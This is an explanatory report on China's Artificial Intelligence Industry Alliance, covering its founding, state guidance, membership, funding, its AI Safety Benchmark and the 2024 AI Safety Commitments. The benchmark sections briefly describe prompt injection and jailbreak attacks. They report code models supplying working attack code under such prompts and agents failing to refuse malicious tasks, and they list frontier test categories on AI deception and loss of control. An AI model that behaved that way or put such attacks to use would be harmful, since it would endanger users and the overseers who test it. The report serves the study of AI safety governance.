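# China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance: founding, funding and safety-governance work

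## What the alliance is, who directs it and who pays for it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟) is a Chinese membership body for companies, universities and state institutions that work on artificial intelligence. It began on 13 October 2017 under the guidance of four central government bodies. Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, "the industry ministry" from here on). The alliance drafts technical specifications, publishes research reports, holds competitions and conferences, and introduces AI companies to customers and investors.

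That work includes safety. CAICT runs a series of model tests, the AI Safety Benchmark, through the alliance. In December 2024 the alliance published the AI Safety Commitments, six promises that 17 Chinese companies signed at the outset. The value of the tests and promises depends partly on who controls and funds the alliance.

### What an industry alliance is

An industry alliance (产业联盟) brings together companies, universities and government bodies to carry out industrial policy. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, report that a government sponsor usually sets up the alliance, gives it money and favourable policies, and supervises its decisions. Chinese researchers had studied similar arrangements in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and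 concluded that they suit strategic new industries and basic research. The state is much more involved in the Chinese version. A state-affiliated research centre counted 83 alliances in China's AI sector in 2017 and 190 in 2019. Local governments encouraged companies to join. Hangzhou made participation in its technology alliance a condition of certain research subsidies, and Wuhan reserved some of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an alliance took part.

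Unlike a ministry, an alliance cannot license a product or fine a company, and it can be looser than a trade association. *上海市行业协会商会章程示范文本* (2026), the model charter for trade associations from Shanghai's civil affairs bureau (上海市民政局), defines a trade association as a registered, non-profit legal person that companies in the same industry form together with related organisations and individuals. *团体标准化发展联盟章程(草案)* (SOSDA, 2017), the draft charter of an alliance of Chinese standards-writing societies, describes that alliance as a voluntary non-profit body without legal personality, which accepts supervision from the state's standards authorities. It is unclear whether the AIIA is a legal person. This matters for its accounts, because a body without legal personality normally needs a host to employ its staff and hold its money.

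The AIIA exists mainly to help the Chinese AI industry grow, whereas a safety institute studies and tests the risks of AI systems. China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes is a separate network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety", that a system does no harm, or "security", that it withstands attack, so translators have to choose between them each time. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the national AI plan uses "safe" where the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI development, and "secure" where it calls for "secure and controllable" applications. SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), a profile by a standards-monitoring project that the European Commission co-finances,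 lists a working group on "safety" and a committee on "security governance". A promise or test concerning anquan may therefore be about chatbots that give dangerous advice, the theft of models, or both, and readers can't tell which from the English word alone.

*Self-discipline* (自律) is the policy term for voluntary rules that an industry sets for itself, usually with official approval. No statute compels a company to sign, but the state does not leave the matter to the companies. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) records that an industry ministry official included stronger industry self-regulation in one of four policy priorities at the alliance's February 2026 plenary meeting, and that the president of CAICT then listed self-discipline among the alliance's five tasks for the year.

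### The founding

Luong and Arnold trace the plan for a national AI alliance to 2016, when the government proposed using central and local resources to start one in its three-year "Internet Plus" action plan for AI. The better-known mandate came on 20 July 2017, when the State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. A clause that Luong and Arnold quote called on leading companies, sector organisations, research bodies and universities to jointly set up an "AI Industry and Technology Innovation Alliance of China".

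The plan uses a slightly different name, but its link to the AIIA is clear enough. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the founding meeting and promised the ministry's strong support for the alliance's part in implementing the plan. Preparations probably began before the State Council published the plan in July, in which case the plan publicly endorsed a project that CAICT and its partners had already started. *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a CAICT slide deck by Wang, lists a series of meetings that began in June and included the preparatory meetings for the alliance and its council.

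The State Council's plan also divided roles under the heading of market dominance. Companies would choose technical routes and take the main role in setting commercial product standards, while government would handle planning, policy support, market regulation, ethical rules and the protection of anquan (safety and security). An alliance in which companies hold most of the seats and ministries provide guidance fits that division.

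The alliance was inaugurated on 13 October 2017. Its four guiding bodies were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning commission), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the industry ministry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the NDRC, said at the ceremony that companies and institutes urgently needed to unite across the whole industrial chain. More than 240 companies and institutes had joined by that day, according to *China calls for AI alliance*, a China Daily report (Cheng, 2017).

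Another alliance with a similar name, the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Alliance (CAIIIA), had started four months earlier. Intel China, iFlytek and JD.com were among the founders of this non-profit body under the China Center for Information Industry Development, according to China Daily's *China forms 1st AI alliance* (2017). It aimed to incubate 50 AI products and 40 firms within three years. CAIIIA has no part in the AIIA's safety work.

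### Who directs it

English-language descriptions put three different parties in charge of the AIIA: four government agencies, the industry ministry, or CAICT. Each has some basis.

The four agencies sponsored the alliance's founding and still give it guidance. Luong and Arnold write that the agencies "led" the group of institutions that set it up, and Wang writes that it was founded under their "supervision". The mobile operators' association GSMA (2025), which signed a partnership with the alliance that June, says the alliance operates under their "guidance". "Guidance" describes the present arrangement best, since none of these accounts shows the agencies handling the alliance's daily business.

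The industry ministry is formally just one of the four agencies, but in practice it is the most visible. It is CAICT's parent, and a deputy director-general of its science and technology department gave a keynote speech at both the February and April 2026 plenary meetings. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), an account of the April meeting, presents the alliance as the link between industry and this ministry and does not mention the other three agencies.

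CAICT runs the alliance. Cheng reported at the launch that institutes such as CAICT would lead it, and GSMA calls CAICT "an initiator". The founding institutions also included the China Electronics Standardization Institute. It is fair to call the alliance's secretariat "part of CAICT", but the description doesn't fit the members, some of whom are CAICT's clients or compete with one another, and who do not answer to the academy.

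Wei Kai has held senior roles in the alliance, CAICT and the industry ministry's AI standards committee. Wei presented the alliance's annual report in February 2026 as head of its General Group. A membership listing by WIC (2025), the World Internet Conference organisation, names Wei as director of CAICT's AI research institute, which supplies much of the alliance's expertise. By April 2026 Wei was also secretary general of the ministry's committee, known as MIIT/TC1, which can turn the alliance's drafts into official sector standards. The April meeting was partly about building a process for turning early drafts into ministry standards.

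Formally, the general meeting of all members is the alliance's highest body. Wang's organisation chart shows a council below it, with a steering committee, an expert committee and a secretariat, and ten working groups underneath. In 2025 the alliance added a Strategic Committee, chaired by Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of the industry ministry. Gao Tongqing, who holds a senior advisory post at the state-owned operator China Mobile, is a vice chair of the committee. SESEC names these two senior officers in its accounts of the 2026 meetings, but it does not name the chair of the board or list the current vice-chairs, the tier that matters most for judging the state's influence.

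### Who the members are

The best evidence on that tier is several years old. Luong and Arnold took the membership list from the alliance's website as it stood on 26 March 2020 and looked up every entry in company websites, press coverage and commercial databases. The alliance claimed 630 members at the time, but the list had 567 names: 28 vice-chairs of the board, 189 board members and 350 ordinary members. The list included 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities, a category that included state-affiliated think tanks.

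The alliance described itself as driven by the market and dominated by companies, and most of its members were companies. State-owned enterprises and government bodies made up 78 of the listed members, about one in seven, but their share rose with rank. They held 9 percent of the ordinary tier, 19 percent of the board tier and nearly half of the vice-chair seats. The vice-chairs included China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE, China Electronics Corporation and the missile and space contractor China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

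Luong and Arnold conclude that when the priorities of the central government and industry differ, the alliance's activities probably follow the government's. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on who holds seats. They had no minutes or voting records showing the state prevailing over a private company in a disagreement, and they concede that state-owned enterprises do not obey every order from above. They also define state-owned enterprises broadly, counting any company with a state-affiliated shareholder in the business database Qichacha, apparently with no minimum stake. Some of the "state" seats may therefore belong to firms that the state only partly owns.

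The alliance was centred on Beijing, where 43 percent of its members were located. The study counts 244 members in Beijing, 89 in Shanghai, 36 in Shenzhen and 30 in Guangzhou, China's four largest and richest cities. These counts add up to 399, but the study's text gives the total as 439, or 71 percent of members. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because 399 is 71 percent of the 564 members whose location the study recorded, while 439 would be 78 percent. A total of 439 would also bring the study's city groups to 602 members, more than the 567 names on the list.

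The alliance has since more than doubled in size.

| Date | Members | Vice-chair / board / ordinary | Working groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 241 | 14 / 140 / 87 | 10 | Wang |
| March 2020 | 567 on the list | 28 / 189 / 350 | 10 | Luong and Arnold |
| November 2024 | 1,102 | no breakdown | 36 | SESEC |
| February 2026 | 1,439 | no breakdown | 45 | SESEC |

Most of the early growth was in ordinary members, who rose from 36 percent of the total a month after the founding to 62 percent in 2020, so a smaller share of members had a seat on the board. The alliance reported 337 new members for 2025, exactly the difference between its totals of 1,102 and 1,439. Either nobody left in more than a year, or the alliance counts admissions without subtracting departures, or it calculated the number of newcomers from the two totals. The gap between 630 claimed members and 567 listed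 ones in the CSET study also suggests that it does not subtract departures. The headline total is best read as the number of organisations that have joined, and is a poor guide to how many take part.

It is unclear whether the state still holds nearly half of the top tier. A former vice minister chairs the new Strategic Committee and a China Mobile executive is a deputy, which does not suggest that the state is reducing its role.

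### Where the money comes from

Much less information is available about the alliance's finances than about its membership. Searches in Chinese and English turned up no AIIA charter (章程) or schedule of dues (会费), so it is unknown what vice-chairs, board members and ordinary members pay, if anything. Both documents may well be on the alliance's website or held by its members. *International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)*, a page from the Turkish university METU, describes a different alliance, a Hong Kong body with the same initials and free membership.

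However, Luong and Arnold write in a single sentence of their conclusion that the AIIA "continues to draw financial support from the Chinese government". They give no amount, paying agency or footnote. The claim is consistent with their report that Chinese industry alliances usually receive money from a government sponsor, and with the prize money described below, but it is weak evidence that the alliance receives a regular grant towards its running costs.

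CAICT, a state research academy, may also subsidize the alliance through staff salaries, which would not appear as a grant. The people who present the alliance's annual report and host its meetings hold posts at CAICT. It probably pays their salaries, though no published account confirms this. If it does, it covers part of the cost of the secretariat regardless of what members contribute. The alliance may also earn fees. SESEC's 2024 profile mentions advice to companies on complying with the rules for generative AI, but not whether companies pay for it.

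Even if dues covered all of the alliance's costs, some of its income would come from state-owned companies such as China Mobile, unlike that of a trade association of private firms. How much came from such companies would depend on how steeply dues rose with rank. Based on the 2020 member list, they would have paid about one-seventh of the total under a flat fee, and close to half if the vice-chairs had paid nearly all of it. Judging how independent the alliance's income is of the state would therefore require a current list of members as well as a published fee schedule.

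Money that passes through the alliance's competitions is a separate matter, and here there are figures. The alliance holds national contests for AI companies, and finalists typically come away with some mix of venture capital, tax benefits, research subsidies, start-up services and office space. In 2018 iDeepWise (深思考人工智能), a company that works on brain-inspired AI, won first place in the alliance's medical AI competition. Luong and Arnold list what it received:

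- 500,000 yuan in cash, about $75,400
- 6 million yuan in research and development subsidies, spread over three years, about $905,000
- 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund, about $3 million

Adding these sums to get 26.5 million yuan would be misleading because they are different kinds of money. The cash was a prize, and the subsidies were public support for future research. The largest sum, 20 million yuan, was an investment, for which an investor ordinarily gets a stake in return. Nothing in the account suggests that this money ever belonged to the alliance, and it is unclear from the account who provided the cash and the subsidies.

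The alliance's contribution was to choose the winner, which Luong and Arnold call picking winners on the state's behalf. The sums are small by the industry's standards but could be decisive for a young company, so start-ups have a reason unrelated to dues to stay on good terms with the alliance. The 26.5 million yuan is prize money that the alliance helps to hand out, not a measure of the state's funding of the alliance itself, and it doesn't show what the secretariat costs to run or who pays for it.

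Even less information is available about funding for safety work. We found no published budget for the alliance's safety and security groups, the AI Safety Benchmark or any follow-up to the AI Safety Commitments, and no count of the staff who do this work. For 2025, the alliance reported 58 technical specifications, 13 research reports and 223 industry events across all subjects. These figures don't show how much of its effort went into safety, or whether the companies being tested help pay for the testing.

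## The alliance's trustworthy-AI rules and safety tests

The alliance works on safety through pledges and tests. In a pledge, companies state principles and promise to follow them. In a test, an examiner gives a model questions or tasks and measures how it responds. A company that has set up every review and committee it pledged can still release a model that fails a test, and a model can pass even if its maker has made no pledge.

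### The 2019 Joint Pledge

On 31 May 2019 the alliance published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry and invited comments until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives all 18 articles, most of them general. Signatories would protect human dignity, avoid bias, respect privacy, make their systems explainable and make clear who is responsible at each stage. They would also hold ethical reviews, help retrain workers displaced by AI, and accept supervision by society. The draft sets no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties.

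Article 5 requires AI to be "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控); the translation gives both "secure" and "safe" because *anquan* can mean either. A company would assess the risks of its systems throughout their life, make them harder to tamper with, and ensure that people could supervise them and promptly take over. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, notes that Chinese policymakers often seem to use "controllable" to mean China's sovereign control over AI. The clause on human takeover shows that the drafters of Article 5 had at least the technical meaning in mind, that people can control the system.

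It is unclear what became of the draft, and there is no good evidence that any company signed the pledge. In June 2019, New America could not tell whether all members would sign a final version, and later accounts give neither an adopted text nor a list of signatories. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that companies "agreed" to help write standards under the pledge, but its source is the translation of the draft.

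Under Article 11, signatories would make principles such as controllability and privacy easier to measure, and would build the capacity to assess them. CAICT, the alliance's secretariat, has since built much of that capacity itself.

### "Trustworthy AI" and the safety groups

CAICT and the alliance use "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) mainly as the label for a programme of product assessments that dates from 2021. The assessments cover how well a product works, how mature it is for practical use, and what risks it carries. Many of the risk categories concern content governance, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* finds the programme of limited relevance to safety. A "trustworthy" certificate for a translation tool, for example, may mean only that the tool translates well.

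Even so, the programme is popular. In 2021 CAICT's evaluation laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. Several experts told the survey's researchers that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps sell a product. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, adds that certificates appeal to government buyers and give companies a sense of where regulation is heading, though they don't offer full legal protection. The alliance and CAICT certify products including deep-learning software and face-recognition turnstiles.

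Several groups within the alliance now handle safety:

- The Safety and Security Governance Committee, founded in September 2023, is the most important. Shi Lin, a director at CAICT, heads it. In March 2024 CAICT and the social enterprise Concordia AI began using the committee to collect companies' best practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models.
- The Science and Technology Ethics working group held its inauguration in January 2024.
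- The Policy and Law working group is older. It held a forum on the legal regulation of artificial general intelligence in January 2024, and has discussed a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars.

In October 2023, the alliance also announced a "Deep Alignment" project to produce a practical guide to aligning AI with human values. A year later, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no output from it.

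### Does alliance work shape regulation?

Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, also for Carnegie, that the alliance's involvement has foreshadowed regulation. In Singer's account, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the pattern holds, the alliance's current work on advanced AI previews future law.

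According to Sheehan, the CAC, China's internet regulator, had the alliance create a Cyberspace Technical Committee in early 2019, which Shi Lin also led. In its first year the committee drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance, and began collecting examples of deepfake software and working out how to evaluate deepfake detectors. It also wrote a self-discipline pledge in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "healthy online culture". This narrower pledge is more relevant to Singer's claim than the Joint Pledge of May 2019, because the latter mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes.

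Sheehan's chronology runs as follows:

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to April 2018 | Reprimands for the news app Toutiao, then a three-week block on downloads | CAC |
| Early 2019 | Order to set up the technical committee | CAC |
| November and December 2019 | Early rules on deepfakes and on recommended content | CAC, with two other agencies on deepfakes |
| By 2020 | Certification for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems | The alliance |
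| December 2020 | Five-year legal plan that names both technologies | Communist Party Central Committee |
| August to December 2021 | Full rules on recommendation algorithms, from draft to signing | CAC, joined by three other agencies |
| January to November 2022 | Full rules on "deep synthesis", including deepfakes, from draft to signing | CAC, joined by two other agencies |

The alliance's work came before the full rules, but the CAC commissioned that work and drafted the rules. The order of events would have been the same if the CAC had ignored the committee's work. The regulator had punished Toutiao before the committee existed. Its rules of late 2019 already required labels on fake video and human intervention in lists of trending topics, and the later regulations kept both requirements. Even the users' right to choose, which appears to come from the committee's pledge, has a counterpart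 in the CAC's rules of December 2019.

Sheehan traces some provisions to outside sources, but none to the alliance. People who advised on the recommendation rules said that a magazine exposé about delivery riders had led to the protections for workers. The clause on unfair competition probably came from the market regulator. "Deep synthesis" entered policy debate after Tencent's research institute promoted it in May 2020 as a less negative term than "deepfake". Tencent was a vice-chair of the alliance at the time of the Joint Pledge, but it promoted the term through its own think tank.

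The committee probably still had some influence on regulation, because the CAC had limited technical expertise, relied heavily on outside specialists, and could use the committee to learn about the technology and try out ideas. Sheehan claims little more than that. Singer's term "foundation" is too strong for the evidence, which comes from a single committee, and nobody has counted the alliance projects that led to no regulation. The alliance's work probably predicts regulation well when a regulator has requested that work, and less well otherwise.

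### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

CAICT and the alliance's safety committee published the first results of the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. More than 30 organisations launched the benchmark together, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The first round covered Meta's Llama 2 and seven Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Zhipu's ChatGLM3.

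CAICT invites developers to enter their models, then tests them with prompts from three areas:

- **Red lines** (底线红线): politically sensitive and illegal content.
- **Data security**: personal privacy and corporate secrets.
- **Social ethics**: bias, insults, public morality, and users' mental and physical health. This area also includes "AI consciousness", which covers appeals for rights and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers.

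The consciousness category is hard to interpret. A model that writes that it deserves rights may only be echoing its training data, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could not establish whether the test's designers treat such answers as evidence about the model or worry about their effect on users.

In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the plain questions. These include prompt injection, which slips hostile instructions into the text a model processes, and jailbreaking, which words a request so that the model drops its restrictions. CAICT now counts more than 20 methods and over a million test items, compared with 400,000 questions in 2024, but it describes the methods only in general terms. The size of the collection is also a poor guide to the size of a given round, since the first round used 7,343 questions in 12 categories.

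Each model in that round received two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals as successes. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions well, refuses 20 and gives harmful or wrong answers to 10, its Responsibility Score is 70 percent and its Safety Score is 90 percent. The difference between the two is its refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so comparing the scores shows when a developer has made a model safer by making it less useful. As defined, neither score accounts for severity, so a failure on insults counts as much as one on dangerous chemicals.

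CAICT named the eight models but did not reveal which model received which score. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, found the same practice in later rounds. This is a serious weakness because customers cannot use the results to choose a safer model, and developers with poor scores face no public pressure to improve, while those with good scores can advertise them.

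Ding also complained that the updates were shrinking. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to present falsehoods as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* repeated the complaint and reported that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination tests had error rates above 10 percent. Ding had overlooked a detailed set of tests on models that write code, and withdrew the criticism in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

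The correction was fair, but some of the criticism still holds. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China found that the results published in 2025 covered only hallucination and code security, a much narrower range than in April 2024. CAICT deserves credit for persistence, though. Of the three Chinese safety benchmarks Ding checked in 2025, only CAICT's had regular updates, with new results every quarter. The other two had not been updated for about a year and a half.

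### The code-model test

To build the benchmark's code test, CAICT took fragments of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky samples and combined them with attack prompts. The test has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods.

In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Full results followed in November, and AI Safety in China summarises them by type of task:

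- When the request was in ordinary language, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Some 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- Against more advanced prompt attacks, models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
- When the task was to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases.
- When the task was to explain code in words, models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

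These results are poor, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them. The danger is real, as CAICT itself warns that such models could enable widespread autonomous cyberattacks. However, the summaries do not include a success rate for non-experts working without a model, so it is unclear how much the models helped. The models also date from mid-2025, so the figures are old by late-2026 standards.

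Most of these results are also anonymous, but some can be partly inferred from the published totals. Eleven of the 15 models received a medium or high rating, and only six came from companies other than Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high. The totals do not allow a similar conclusion about DeepSeek.

### Red-teaming

A benchmark runs a prepared set of prompts, so its results can be compared across models, but it tends to miss weaknesses that its designers did not foresee. Red-teaming can find some of these weaknesses. Before a model's release, testers attack it as a hostile user would and change their approach as they learn. CAICT's 2026 report recommends that specialist teams do this, paying particular attention to long conversations and to prompts that mix text with images or other media.

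Chinese rules on advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan. That leaves much of it to the companies. CAICT has also done some adversarial testing, and reports that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher, or three times as high, under attack. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 or from 20 to 60. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found "sensitive categories" in 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model, and called this a new type of *content* risk.

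### Version 2.0 and the risks it adds

Much of the testing shares that emphasis on content. Of the 12 categories in the first round, only dangerous chemicals and anti-human tendencies come close to catastrophic risk. The others include pornography, bias and intellectual property. According to AI Safety in China's summary, a November 2025 CAICT report acknowledged that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks (those from the most advanced models) and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The report gave loss of control over AI a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

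Version 2.0 of the benchmark partly closes the gap. CAICT describes it as a 2025 update with five parts: content, protection against attacks, applications, use in particular settings, and frontier risks. The part on settings covers industries such as energy, finance and transport, and the frontier part covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China dates the release to 10 February 2026, so CAICT apparently finished the design some time before the launch.

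CAICT has started with the more practical risks. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 covered AI agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. A benchmark that tested only text would have missed this. The alliance has also begun security tests of cloud services that host OpenClaw, an agent whose rapid spread in China prompted several official warnings in early 2026.

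CAICT then invited companies to register for a larger set of evaluations in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. The announcement's five categories differed from the five parts of version 2.0. They included the safety of code models, AI smartphones and platforms for building models, and the use of agents to automate security work. In the spring of 2026 it was still unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks.

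Until it does, the frontier part is a plan for testing, not evidence about any model. It is also weak evidence that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, a belief that China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats with caution. CAICT concedes in its 2026 report that the industry has no agreed system of safety tests and that results from different testing bodies are hard to compare.

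## What Chinese companies promised in December 2024

CAICT runs the AI Safety Benchmark itself, whereas under the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), companies promise to test their own models and take a range of other precautions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* dates the signing to 24 December 2024 and describes the commitments as the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. According to CAICT's 2026 report, however, CAICT drafted the text and published it through the alliance, so the commitments were not purely the industry's own initiative. It is unclear how much say the companies had in the wording.

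AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The preamble describes the promises as self-regulation and a "code of conduct", subject to "the oversight of all stakeholders", but does not name a specific overseer.

### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, which covers organisation, a company would put someone in charge of AI safety and security, set up a specialist team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development to deployment. It would also set out how it identifies and responds to risks. Anyone with access to the company could easily verify most of this, such as whether the team exists.

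The standard the team should apply is much vaguer. Companies would define "realistic" risk baselines and take "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model as open source. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised text whose English version of this passage is almost identical, includes the Chinese wording. "Realistic" translates 符合实际需求的, literally "that meet actual needs", which could mean the needs of public safety or those of the business. "Appropriate" translates 相应的, or "corresponding", presumably to the risks of the release, though the sentence doesn't specify this. The vagueness matters most for open-source models, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

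CAICT has since hinted at a stricter reading of "baseline". Its 2026 report gives the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a model's risk rating helps determine whether the company may deploy it. A signatory could adopt this kind of baseline, but Commitment I does not require it.

Under Commitment II, specialists would red-team each model before its release or update. For large models, they would give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The priorities don't include cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, though they are sensible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The commitment sets no pass mark and requires no outside tester. It also doesn't require a company to delay a model that does badly, so a company could find serious faults and release the model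 anyway without breaking the commitment.

Commitment III, on data, is the most specific. Companies promised to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data, and to deal with it promptly. They would encrypt operational data and restrict access to business secrets, personal information and databases that users upload. They would also stop their models from revealing such material without authorisation.

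Commitment IV covers the hardware and software that AI systems run on. Companies would monitor both, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), report the weaknesses they find and prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. The commitment does not specify how often companies would run the tests or who would receive the reports. Even so, an auditor could check most of Commitments III and IV with standard information security methods.

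Under Commitment V, on transparency, companies promised to disclose their safety measures and explain what their models can do, where they are suitable and where they fall short. They also promised to warn the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means, so a few lines in a service agreement might be enough. Companies need not publish their test results or the baselines they set under Commitment I, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model met its developer's own standard.

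In Commitment VI, companies promised to research frontier risks. They would study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots, and share their findings with the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, singles out this commitment as matching international priorities. Commitment VI is the only one of the six that touches on loss of control. But it sets no minimum budget or number of staff and does not mention deliberate misuse, which the 2025 Framework added.

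### Who signed and who was missing

The AGORA text lists the signatories by their registered names, some of them translated so literally that they are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. Under their familiar names, the 17 are:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent
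- **Language-model start-ups:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI companies:** 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Security:** 360
- **State-owned telecoms operators:** China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary)

Volcano Engine signed, but its parent, ByteDance, did not, so it is unclear whether the promises cover models that other parts of ByteDance release. The same question arises for China Telecom.

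The list includes most of China's leading developers, but Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest are missing. Concordia AI's review counts all three among the leading Chinese language-model start-ups, and Singer names Moonshot as one of the companies whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1.

Indifference to safety is an unlikely explanation for their absence. In June 2024 the chief executives of these three companies and Zhipu discussed safety at a conference in Beijing. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with "its own intentions". Of the four companies, only Zhipu was among the first signatories six months later. None of the accounts of the signing explains why the other three were missing or says whether the alliance invited them.

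### The Seoul Commitments compared

Zhipu had already signed a similar document. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, it and 15 other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually known as the Seoul Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

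The two texts compare as follows:

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra priorities for large ones |
| Internal structure | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialist teams |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists, before each release or update |
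| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines |
| Risk above the limit | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | No specific duty |
| Transparency | A published framework, plus public reports on capabilities and limitations | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Data | No specific duty | Checks for poisoning, encryption and access controls |
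| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity, mainly to protect unreleased model weights | Monitoring, penetration tests and emergency plans |
| Open source | No mention | "Appropriate" measures |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Incentives to find and report them | No specific duty |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None |

Most of the overlap between the Chinese text and the Seoul Commitments is with one paragraph of the Seoul Commitments, which lists current best practices. The Chinese text has counterparts to that paragraph's items on red-teaming, cybersecurity, public reporting of what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to address the world's greatest challenges.

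The Chinese commitments overlap much less with the central part of the Seoul Commitments, which concerns thresholds. Under the Seoul text, a company has to define in advance the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, monitor how close its models are to that point, and set out what it will do if one reaches it. The thresholds should be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. A Chinese "baseline" could serve as such a threshold, but only if the company chose to write it that way.

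CAICT's 2026 report plays down this difference. It summarizes the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Singer also blurs the difference, writing that under both texts companies would use red-teaming to identify severe threats. Commitment II includes red-teaming but doesn't mention severe threats.

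The Chinese text covers more models than the Seoul Commitments. It requires signatories to test their less capable models before release, as well as their best ones. The Seoul Commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose models are somewhat behind could argue that it has no duties under them.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, MLex (2025) reported. The British government simply updated the list on its website three days before the Paris summit, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* remarks on how quietly this happened. The additions brought the number of Seoul signatories to 20. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also signed the Chinese text.

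### What happens if a model can help make a biological weapon?

Suppose a company is about to release its most advanced model, and its testers find that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon.

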